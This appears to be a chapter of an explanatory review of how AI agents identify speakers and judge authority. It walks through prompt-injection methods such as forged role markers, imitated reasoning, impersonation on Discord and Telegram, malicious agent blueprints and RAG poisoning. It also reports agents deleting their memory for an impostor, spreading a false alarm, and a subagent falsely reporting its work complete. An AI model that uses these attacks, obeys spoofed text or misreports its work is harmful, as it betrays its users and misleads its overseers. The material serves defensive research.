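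This works only if the labels are right. If a clerk copies 7702 from the email into the supplier record, and the software treats everything in that record as trusted, the next payment will go to the fraudster. The number must therefore keep its untrusted label when copied, until someone confirms the number by telephone. A trusted label also doesn't show that a number is current. If the supplier has moved to account 4417 and nobody has confirmed the change by telephone, the rule will still allow a payment to the old account, 2086. Defenders accept that risk because the bank may return a payment to a closed account, whereas a fraudster will try to move the money before anyone notices.

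## Can a model tell who is speaking to it?

The software that runs an agent labels each piece of text as coming from the user or from a tool. Training a model to rank instructions by their source is useful only if the model also reads those labels correctly. In recent experiments, models often failed at this simple task.

### A reliable rule and two shortcuts

The reliable way to identify the speaker is to read the role beside the latest genuine marker, which only the software can insert. Edelman and colleagues proved that even a tiny model could follow this rule. Their design has two layers, each with one attention head, a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. The first head checks whether the token just before each role word is a genuine marker. The second finds the latest role word that passed this check. With suitable settings, the design gives the right answer for any conversation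 up to a chosen length, even if a message contains imitation markers or copies another role's style.

One of the settings controls how much an imitation marker counts. At zero, the model ignores imitations, and at one, it treats them as genuine. Ordinary conversations contain no imitations, so the model gives the same answers on them at either value. Training only on such conversations therefore does not favor the safe value, zero.

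A model can also infer the role from the text alone, since a short instruction probably comes from the user and a block of data probably comes from a tool. This too works nearly always in training. These shortcuts first give different answers from the reliable rule during an attack.

### The same request from the user and from an impostor

Edelman and colleagues attacked leading models by planting text in a tool's result. The text imitated the markers that end a tool result, then added a fake exchange in which the model replied and the user made a new request.

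A model that refuses such a request may have recognised the forgery, or it may object to the task no matter who asks. To separate these explanations, the researchers added a control condition in which the real user finished one task with the agent and then made the attacker's request. Dividing the impostor's success rate by the real user's measures how much of the user's authority the impostor obtained.

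For each model, they ran this comparison on over a hundred random pairs of a user task and an attacker's task. The pairs came from the office tasks in AgentDojo, the test that Costa and colleagues used for FIDES.

| Model | Impostor's rate as a share of the real user's | Carried out for the impostor | Carried out for the real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
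| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Opus 5 had one of the lower impostor success rates, but it carried out slightly fewer of these requests for its real user, so its caution came from the tasks and not from knowing who had asked. The ratio of the impostor's success rate to the real user's was over 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and the researchers doubt that the model prefers impostors. The impostor's rate shows how often an attack would succeed, while the ratio is the better guide to whether the model recognises its user.

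The real user's rates are low partly because some of AgentDojo's attack tasks are obviously malicious. One is to forward a security code to a stranger and then delete the email. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a simpler test with 24 tasks involving bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and the weather. Any task could be the user's request in one run and the attacker's in another. Without an attack, every model made the right tool call more than 95% of the time.

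The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time against Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted better, with the attack succeeding 72.5% of the time, but the AgentDojo results show that this resistance doesn't carry over to other tasks. Some of the attacker's tasks would be serious in an accounts department, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an outside account.

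### Tools that alter the text

These results assume that the attacker's text reaches the model unchanged, which favors the attacker. Many tools change text on the way. AgentDojo, for example, normally puts tool results into a data format called YAML and escapes special characters, which means writing them as codes. An imitation marker then looks less like the real one.

Edelman and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a model that relied on genuine markers would not need this protection. They also repeated the AgentDojo test under stricter conditions. With the usual YAML format, GPT-5.4 carried out 49.6% of the impostor's requests and 57.3% of the real user's, a ratio of 87%. The attack did not work on Opus 5 in this format. But when they switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the line breaks and quotation marks, the ratio was 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5.

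Escaping takes little effort and is worth doing, but an operator can't assume it will work. It stopped the attack on one model in one format but failed to stop it on the same model in the other format.

### How much depends on style

The idea that models identify who is speaking by how a text sounds comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, published in March 2026 by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They examined models with probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about a token, in this case its role, from the numbers a model computes while processing it.

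The researchers trained the probes on passages of ordinary web text, presenting each one under five roles: the developer's instructions, the user's message, the model's private reasoning, its reply and a tool's output. Because the wording was the same each time, a probe could learn only how the label changed the model's internal numbers.

They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. The probes still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from a user, depending on the model, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the models relied on the label, the probes should have identified nearly all of the text as a tool's.

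Ye and colleagues also showed that this confusion affects what models do. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer and are supposed to act on its conclusions. The researchers planted text that imitated such reasoning. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. A planted command to upload the file worked 26% of the time on the smallest model and at most 2% of the time on the others. With forged reasoning added, it worked 56% to 70% of the time.

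The forgeries seem to have worked whether or not their arguments were convincing. In chat tests, absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the style of the model's own reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the style caused the mistake.

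Their evidence on ordinary planted commands is less direct. They placed one command in 212 frames, some of which stated that the user had written it, and ran 1,000 attacks. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe for resemblance to a user's text, and 70% when it scored highest. A frame could raise both the probe's score and the success rate for some other reason, such as sounding more urgent. However, the pattern also held among frames that claimed the same role, so the claim alone doesn't explain it. The probes covered four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

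Edelman and colleagues found that style is only part of the explanation. They gave models a conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether those words came from a tool result. Some conversations contained text in the style of the wrong role, with no imitation markers. Others had imitation markers around random web text, whose style gave no clue. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the first kind but failed on the second, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on the first. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't establish a fixed ranking, but they show that a model can resist one kind of deception and still be fooled by the other.

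An instruction's position in the context also matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models the same instructions in different ways and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When a policy at the start of the developer's message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the cases where they acted. A rule that an agent follows on one model may therefore no longer be followed when an operator moves the agent to another.

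### Training against one deception at a time

Developers could add spoofed messages to the training data, and models have become better at resisting crude attacks. Edelman and colleagues studied what a model learns from such training by building a very small model and an artificial language. Users and tools favoured different words in this language, so the words alone usually identified the speaker.

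They trained the model in the same order as a commercial one. The first stage used mostly unlabelled text, with a few conversations whose speakers were marked in plain text, as in a chat log pasted into a web page. The second stage used conversations with genuine markers. After this stage, the model identified speakers almost perfectly in normal conversations, but it did so from their wording. A tool message that used a user's vocabulary misled it, while imitation markers had little effect.

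The third stage taught the model to resist misleading vocabulary, but imitation markers, which it had previously ignored, now fooled it. An attack that combined both methods worked both before and after this training. The researchers examined which tokens the model relied on and found that it had switched from the words to the markers without learning to tell real markers from false ones.

A model this small might not behave like a large one, so they also trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Before this training, it failed every attack in the quoted-words test. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the speaker in attacks left out of its training.

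| Attack | Trained on misleading style | Trained on imitation markers |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading style only | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 36.2% | 100% |

The version trained on misleading style was still wrong every time someone imitated the markers it normally sees, which an attacker would try first. A developer whose model scores well against disguised requests after hierarchy training should therefore test it separately against forged markers.

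These figures are also somewhat encouraging, because each version handled new attacks of the kind it was trained on. The researchers trained the two versions separately, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do after training on both kinds. They accept that future models may learn to resist every attack in their paper. But they worry that adding more examples doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the reliable rule, so a new kind of forgery might succeed again.

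### Detecting the mistake from inside

An operator can use the surrounding software to detect when a model makes this mistake. The software already has the true role of every message, so it only needs to determine which role the model has assigned and raise an alarm if the two differ.

Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of a tool result and having the user ask the model whether he had sent it. This caught every attack in 1,000 conversations, with no false alarms in 1,000 clean ones. But it requires extra computation, and an attacker who expects the question can plant an answer to it. When the attacker planted an instruction to attribute everything to the tool, the method caught none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, and 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

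They then trained probes to predict whether the model was treating each token as tool output. The training conversations had genuine markers around strings of random tokens and included no attacks. This worked better than training on realistic text, presumably because random tokens have no style for the probe to learn. If any token in a tool result scores high enough as something other than tool output, the software flags the whole result. Using the highest score rather than the average prevents an attacker from hiding a forgery in a long, otherwise harmless document.

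On both models, the probes could detect more than 99% of successful attacks (those that had deceived the model in at least one of eight attempts) without a false alarm. The probes also caught all 1,000 attacks that included the planted answer, at a threshold set to allow one false alarm in 1,000.

The probes raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean conversations either, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. If a company's agents read 10,000 tool results a day, that could mean 40 false alarms a day, each of which would interrupt a task or need someone's attention. The rate could also be higher on a company's own documents, for example if it archives chat logs.

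Other probes have done less well. Edelman and colleagues trained more than a hundred using Ye and colleagues' method, and even the best detected fewer attacks than the Edelman team's own. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also tried probes of that type on a Qwen and a Gemma model, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These probes measured how closely the planted text resembled the developer's instructions, whereas most impostors pose as the user, and the paper calls the test exploratory. The test doesn't contradict the better result, but it shows that a probe's performance depends heavily on how it is trained and what it measures.

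Only someone with access to a model's internal numbers can use a probe, so a company that rents a model has to rely on the provider. Edelman and colleagues mention that Anthropic already uses probes to flag planted instructions for Opus 5. Their own probes have so far worked on two mid-sized open models, against forgeries designed to deceive the model rather than the probe. An attacker who could test forgeries against the probe might have more success. A probe for role spoofing would also not flag a fraudulent email that gives account 7702 in the supplier's name, because the model would correctly treat the email as text from a tool.

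### A copied name on Discord

Agents also have to tell apart people who are all legitimate users of a chat service. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried to break a handful of agents over two weeks. The agents ran on OpenClaw, had their own email accounts, files and memory, and talked to people on Discord. Each was supposed to put its owner's orders first.

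One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for private information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, a permanent number that Discord assigns, had not changed, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the copied name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from the new channel and accepted the impostor as Chris. It began preparing to shut itself down when told to, and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of past conversations. The researcher also changed Ash's name and gave someone else administrative access.

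Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. They consider this a partial remedy, since an agent may also work on services that lack such an ID. Having ordinary software compare the sender's ID with the owner's would be safer, because a model given the right ID may still be persuaded to overlook it.

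This case shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Ash ran on a single open model, Kimi K2.5, so other models might have behaved differently. The deception was repeatable, though only on the same agent. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash a false story that a named person was planning violence, and Ash sent the warning to its whole mailing list.

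In other cases, agents refused. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags, as well as instructions in an image and in coded text. But many of these messages asked for something plainly harmful, and without a control condition like that of Edelman and colleagues, we can't tell whether the agent recognized the tags as fake or refused because of the request itself. Another agent refused to help a researcher forge the sender's address on an email, even as a harmless exercise.

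A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, from his own address. He claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said a thief had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the story and asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy's account replied that he was still their creator. The researcher's story was false, but a thief in control of the Discord account would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on that account. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, which would have left a real owner with no way to regain control.

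Agents can misidentify speakers even when there is no attacker. One agent in the study read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare the two. Dwyer's coding agent similarly mistook one of its own messages for one of his.

### Older impersonation tests

Two larger tests from late 2025 also measured impersonation, but they define it differently. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who controls a tool and uses its reply to claim to be the user, say that the first task is finished and ask for an urgent new one. The reply doesn't imitate role markers. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on average across ten models, but the rate varied widely between them. It was 0.33% for GPT-5, 7.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 92% for GPT-4o-mini.

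GPT-5 did not refuse harmful tasks in general. It carried out an instruction 49% of the time when Zhang and colleagues put it in a tool's description instead of the tool's reply. Their software placed tool descriptions among the developer's instructions, so the outsider's text carried a trusted label. Even a model that read every label correctly would have been at risk, because the software had mislabeled the text.

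The low figure is also weak evidence about forged markers, which deceived the later GPT-5.4 every time in the simpler test by Edelman and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the training experiments, in which a model learned to ignore one deception and remained vulnerable to another.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack in which the user's request contains a false claim, such as that an administrator has asked for the work. The model can identify the speaker correctly and still be wrong about the speaker's authority. The test used groups of four agents. In one arrangement, where agents decided for themselves which agent to pass the work to, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. Success rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 98% across the three arrangements the researchers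 built with Microsoft's AutoGen software.

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute this to deference to authority, and assume that a well-aligned agent would refuse the same request without the mention of an administrator. But they also report that the agents often carried out openly malicious tasks and rarely refused, so mentioning an administrator may have made little difference. Running the same requests without the mention would have measured its effect.

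The percentages from TAMAS and MSB are a poor guide to agents in use today because the models tested are now old. TAMAS used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, among others, and the newest models in MSB, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from August 2025. Edelman and colleagues' results are more relevant because they include Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

### What would settle the question

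A decisive test would give a model the same request in three ways: from the real user, in a tool result that impersonates the user, and in a tool result with no disguise. A model that can identify its user should carry out most of the user's requests and treat the two tool results alike. If it carried out the spoofed request more often than the undisguised one, the difference would measure the effect of spoofing alone. Edelman and colleagues' control condition allows a comparison between the real user and the impostor, but not between the spoofed and undisguised tool results.

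The test should present text in the formats real tools use, since the result for Opus 5 changed completely between YAML and JSON. It should also include forgeries unlike any in the model's training, written by attackers who can see which attempts fail and try again. On familiar attacks, a model could score well by learning another shortcut instead of the reliable rule.

The same test could show whether changing a model's design works better than more training. Researchers could try forged markers on models with role embeddings or separate streams, which mark the speaker in a way that no sender can imitate in a message. If such a model resisted new forgeries without special training, that would be strong evidence that the current weakness lies in how models receive text. If it also failed, operators would have more reason to keep using the surrounding software to identify the speaker, since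 it already has that information.

To test impersonation on a chat service, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with Ash many times, on several models, in old and new channels, with and without the owner's permanent ID. They should also record the failed attempts. Half of the messages should come from the real owner, because an agent that refused everyone would pass a test in which every message came from an impostor.

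## Does a verified identity make a request legitimate?

Models often misjudge who is speaking, so operators have good reason to check identity with ordinary software. But a request can pass such a check and still be illegitimate. The check may prove less than its designers assumed, or it may correctly identify an account that a thief has taken over. Sometimes everyone involved is who they appear to be, but trusting them with the task is a mistake. All of these failures appear in incidents and experiments from 2025 and 2026.

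### A secret that every customer shared

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for help desks and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, also accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack, so employees can order a laptop or report a fault without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot has to identify the program that passed on each message and the employee who wrote it.

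In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, reported that connections ServiceNow had added for outside AI agents did not reliably identify either the program or the employee sending a message. A program proved its identity with a secret similar to a password, but ServiceNow had given every customer the same one. Anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer with these connections switched on. To identify the employee, the software asked for an email address but no password or second proof of identity. It linked the sender to the account with that address and treated all later messages as that employee's.

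This flaw alone would have been of limited use, because an outsider could write to support staff in an administrator's name, but the replies went to a fixed address that the outsider did not control. The AI agents made it far more serious. Costello found that the chatbot could start any active agent that the impersonated employee had permission to use, even one the customer had never made available in chat. An example agent that ServiceNow supplied with the software could create records anywhere in the database. Costello posed as an administrator, had this agent create a user with full administrative rights, and then logged in as that user.

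The agent's model made no obvious mistake. The software attributed the order to an administrator, and a real administrator could have given it. The identity check had already failed before the order reached the model, because many people know an employee's email address, and a secret shared by all customers cannot identify which customer a program belongs to.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts, and it gave patches to customers who run their own. It disclosed the flaw publicly in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and the entry at GCVE, a public database of software flaws, lists exploitation as "none". However, a past attack might be hard to spot, because the software would have treated an intruder's actions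 as an employee's.

ServiceNow also removed the example agent. AppOmni warns that customers can create similar weaknesses through their own settings. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity before linking accounts, having someone approve each agent, and removing unused agents.

### Visitors that name themselves

Public websites often ask for even less proof, so a program can visit under a false name. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports figures from Cequence, a company that protects businesses from automated traffic. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, because attackers were trying out stolen usernames and passwords. The attackers made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents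 Cequence counted across five industries that week.

Cequence also found a real agent that did not identify itself. In September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic appeared on a telephone company's website. Within three weeks, the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed the second login step, looked at bills and put phones in shopping baskets while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser.

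A browser update revealed that the traffic was automated. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but almost all of this traffic switched within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated all its browsers together. Cequence classified more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued while being monitored.

A website that admitted visitors by name would have let in the password thieves and failed to recognise the real agent. The telephone company knew which accounts the visitor had entered with valid logins, but it did not know that a program was acting for its customers or what they had authorised. A delegation token could have provided this information, but only if the agent's operator had sent one and the company could read it.

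These figures come from Cequence, a vendor that doesn't name the customers and gains business if companies worry about such traffic. The company links the September traffic to the new agent based on the timing and the browser update, so the link is plausible but indirect.

A second vendor, Fastly, has reported similar impersonation on a larger scale. Its *AI Bot Cosplay* describes about 6.3 million requests in one day that falsely claimed to come from AI crawlers and similar programs while searching for private files, such as those containing passwords. About 1,600 internet addresses sent 94% of them, nearly all from a single cloud provider, so the total mostly reflects one campaign. Fastly identified the false claims by checking whether each request came from an address belonging to the company it named. Most of the AI traffic on Fastly's network passed this check.

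Impersonation can also damage the reputation of the company whose name the attackers use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that 63% of the visits Cequence saw under the names of Perplexity's agents were attempts to find secrets. Cequence cautioned that this did not show Perplexity was responsible.

Cequence advises websites to judge visitors by what they do and to add checks before payments and changes of payee. This should work well against a program that only visits the sign-in page and always fails to sign in. A thief who has one working password and shops like a customer would be harder to catch. A login by an agent is also becoming less useful as a warning sign. Among the established agents that Cequence tracked, the share of visits that involved an action such as signing in or buying rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November.

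### A genuine account in a thief's hands

Many people control their agents from a phone through a chat service. One test in Okta's *Phishing the agent* used an OpenClaw agent that took orders through Telegram. The researchers assumed that the user had given the agent full access to a computer, including the Apple software that stores passwords, and that an attacker had since taken over the user's Telegram account.

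The attacker asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to retrieve an access token but not to show it in Telegram, saying that would be unsafe. The agent praised this caution and displayed the token in a window on the user's computer, where the attacker could not see it. The attacker then restarted the agent, which wiped its record of the conversation, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted it in the Telegram chat with the token visible.

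Telegram identified the account correctly throughout. Comparing permanent user IDs would have exposed the impostor on Discord, but it would not have helped here because the thief was using the owner's real account. The weak point was the assumption that only the owner could be using it.

The content of the requests might have made the agent suspicious. Okta found that agents built on Claude often noticed signs of malicious intent and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. But whoever controls the account can restart the agent, and in this test restarting it erased its memory of the token.

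Okta staged this attack under assumptions that favoured the attacker, and the test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. Jeremy Kirk, one of the researchers, said in IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* that an attacker has to work "long and slow". He recommended limiting what an agent can reach, and knowing what it is doing and for whom.

Requiring confirmation on a separate device before the agent touched any passwords could also have stopped a thief who had only the Telegram account. Calling the supplier similarly protects the accounts agent against a hijacked mailbox.

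### A malicious agent on a genuine approval page

In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint described an attack that needs no forged identity or stolen account. It uses Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives each of a company's agents its own identity, as NIST and the six security agencies recommend. Companies can create many agents from one template, which Microsoft calls a blueprint. A blueprint from one organisation also works in another if someone there approves it.

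TechRadar's *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents to get access* describes an attack in which the attacker creates a blueprint for agent identities in his own Microsoft environment, chooses its permissions, and sends a link to someone at the target company. The link opens a real Microsoft approval page, so the victim has no fake page to recognise. If the victim approves, Microsoft's system adds the blueprint to the company and lets it create up to 250 agent identities. The attacker then obtains valid access tokens for these identities and can reach whatever their permissions allow.

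The permissions probably matter more than the number of identities, since one agent that could read all the company's email would do plenty of harm. But the company could find the agents difficult to control. Microsoft says in its documentation that nobody can revoke a blueprint's permission to create identities, so the company has to disable or remove the blueprint's local account. IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* adds that some permissions in Proofpoint's tests did not appear in Microsoft's administration portal. The researchers could find them only by examining the tokens while the agents were running, so an administrator who relied on the portal could underestimate an agent's access.

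IlSoftware.it makes clear that Proofpoint demonstrated a technique and did not report a criminal campaign, despite TechRadar's headline. The attacker also needs some information about the targeted company and person. Only an administrator can approve permissions that cover the whole organisation, although company policy may let ordinary employees approve narrower ones.

The attacker did create the blueprint, the page was Microsoft's, and the person who approved the request had the authority to do so. But that person wrongly inferred from the genuine page that the agent should be given access. Under the jurisdiction rule, Microsoft is an authority on which permissions a blueprint requests, but not on how its maker intends to use them.

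A blueprint can be dangerous even if its maker is honest. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warned in June that anyone who could add a credential to a blueprint would gain access to every agent identity based on it, in any organisation. A company that approves a reputable supplier's blueprint therefore also depends on how well the supplier protects it.

Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who may approve outside agents, keep permissions narrow and monitor the records of new agents. A blueprint keeps the same identifier everywhere, so once one company recognises a malicious blueprint, others can search for its identifier.

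### Labels that decide which agent does the work

Orchestrators also use identity when they divide a task among subagents. The surrounding software shows them a description of each subagent, which may name the model it runs on. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies whether these labels determine whose advice an orchestrator follows and which subagent it allows to change files. The paper introduces a test called TrustFork, released in September.

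In each task, an orchestrator directs four subagents and has to rely on them because it cannot inspect or change the files itself. Three subagents serve the user. The researchers give the fourth a private goal that leads it to ignore dangers, follow an attacker's plan, or try to gain as much control over the work as it can. The 30 scenarios include web pages with planted instructions, poisoned memories, and malicious "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install.

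The researchers made 63 versions of each scenario, for a total of 1,890 tasks. They varied the risky subagent's goal, the number of subagents the orchestrator had to consult, and the labels. A label could give a subagent's model, whether that model was a top or cheaper one, or whether it belonged to the same family as the orchestrator's model. The software stored labels separately from models, so the researchers could change a subagent's label without changing its model. They tested eight orchestrator models, each with up to three kinds of surrounding software (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi), for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

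When another subagent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrators still acted on that response 72.0% of the time on average, either by adopting the advice or by letting the risky subagent do the work. The rate ranged from 48.0% for MiniMax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, it was 48.6% in OpenCode.

These percentages apply to a minority of runs. Mao and colleagues list only 760 in which the risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, so the rates for individual systems may be based on few cases. Acting on risky advice did not always lead to serious harm. The two Kimi models had the highest rates in OpenCode but left the least harm there.

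An orchestrator can make this mistake even when every label is true. In one run, the user asked for documentation of an installed skill that contained planted instructions. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the work to a subagent correctly labelled as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from its own family. A second subagent, correctly labelled as Kimi K3, warned that the planted instructions were still active. The orchestrator passed this warning to the first subagent. The first subagent left the instructions in place and reported that the work was complete, and the orchestrator accepted the report.

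Across the eight systems in OpenCode, reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% with true labels to 74.6%. The effect on who did the work was smaller, with the risky response governing what the agents did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

The labels may not account for all of this difference. Each version of a scenario combined one label setting with one group of subagent models, and in Mao and colleagues' example pairs of runs, the group changed along with the label. A comparison that changed only the label and kept the same four models and the same risky subagent would be more convincing.

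Consulting more subagents helped only in part. Requiring the orchestrator to consult all four, rather than letting it choose how many, reduced adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the danger spread fell by only five percentage points, partly because the additional responses often supported the risky one. When the orchestrator had to consult all four and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

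The danger also spread less often when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action rather than after it. Among tasks in which all four responded and contradicting evidence arrived, it spread in 13.4% of those with the earlier correction and 56.5% of those with the later one. Once a dangerous action was complete, the agents repaired the damage in only 3.9% of cases.

### Three defences against misleading labels

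Mao and colleagues tested three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator: hiding the labels, supplying proof that the labels were genuine, and requiring a check before any subagent changed a file. They scored each defence on eight measures, such as whether the orchestrator detected the danger and whether it revised its judgement when new evidence arrived. The table shows the score for harm at the end of the task, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

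| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels proved genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before changes | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence, improving 20 of the 24 scores (eight measures in each of the three kinds of software). The orchestrators detected more dangers, but final harm fell only in OpenClaw and rose slightly in the other two.

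Requiring a check improved six of the eight scores in OpenCode and Pi but only two in OpenClaw. OpenClaw often failed to pass on the subagents' findings, so a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks and the check had little information to use. In OpenCode, checking raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

Proving the labels genuine raised final harm with all three kinds of software, though the rise in OpenClaw was only 0.2 points and could easily be chance. The researchers think harm rose because proof makes a label more persuasive. The proof accurately showed which model a subagent ran on, but it showed nothing else, and the danger came from the private goal in that subagent's instructions. Even so, six of the eight scores improved in Pi. The researchers tested all three defences on a single orchestrator model, so other models might respond differently.

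An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced these scores. They depended on what the evidence supported, whose advice had prevailed and how much harm remained. People can disagree about all of these, so two experts scored 96 of the runs without seeing the judge's answers, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's answer on whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contrary evidence matched the experts' in 92.7% of those runs.

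That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge can score well by recognising the many runs in which nothing of the kind happened. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is high enough to support large differences in the table, such as the gap between 84.0% and 25.0%, but not differences of a point or two. If a system has few contradicted cases, a handful of wrong judgements could noticeably change the figure it contributes to the 72.0% average.

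### The identity specialists' reply

Identity specialists can reply that most of these cases show poor implementation or careless authorisation, and that neither is an argument against proof of identity. ServiceNow's classification of its flaw fits this view. The company listed it under "execution with unnecessary privileges", according to *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

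The reply is convincing for ServiceNow. A separate secret for each customer and a proper login for each employee would have stopped Costello before he reached an agent, and an example agent with fewer powers would have limited the damage. The reply is also convincing for the false names on websites. The marketplace could have refused visitors who used a known agent's name but failed an address check like Fastly's or lacked a valid signature under Web Bot Auth. The attackers could still have dropped the false name and posed as an ordinary browser, as the telephone company's visitor did, so the marketplace would have needed other defences against stolen passwords.

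The reply only partly succeeds for the Okta test. Narrower access would have reduced the loss, and confirmation on another device would have stopped a thief who controlled only the Telegram account. But any proof of identity depends on something a thief might also obtain, and an agent that manages someone's accounts must have access to something valuable.

Proofpoint's attack is a failure of authorisation, but better proof of identity would not have fixed it. A company can let only trained administrators approve outside agents, and they can check a signature to see who made a blueprint. They still have to decide whether that maker should have access, and a verified name is little help if they don't know the maker.

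The reply is weakest for TrustFork. If the software verified which model each subagent ran on, an attacker could no longer swap the labels. But orchestrators also trusted the wrong subagent when the labels were true, and final harm did not fall when the researchers proved the labels genuine. Tighter permissions would help, since a subagent that only reviews a skill doesn't need to install it. When a task does require changes, the orchestrator has to judge each recommendation by the evidence behind it. If a verified subagent reads the fraudster's email and recommends paying account 7702, its recommendation is no more reliable than the email.

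## Does agreement between sources show that information is true?

A subagent with a verified identity can pass on a false account number, and so can a database with a trusted owner. One way to test such a claim is corroboration, which means checking it against independent sources. If nine sources contradict a tenth, the tenth is probably wrong. But sources that agree may not be independent, because attackers can easily repeat a false claim in many places and honest websites often copy from one another.

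### How a few documents take over an answer

Many agents look up information using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software puts the passages most similar to a question in the model's context. A false text can mislead such a system only if the software retrieves it and the model relies on it.

For *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues wrote texts in two parts. One part resembled the expected question, so that the search would find the text, and the other stated the false answer in a few plausible sentences. The researchers planted five texts per question among 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. A system built on PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Texts that only repeated the question were always retrieved but produced the false answer 3% of the time. Texts with only the false statement were retrieved less often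 but produced it 69% of the time.

The software retrieved only five passages for each question, and on average 96% of them were the attacker's, even though the attacker's five texts were among millions. The model received almost no contrary evidence, and a majority vote among the passages would also have chosen the false answer.

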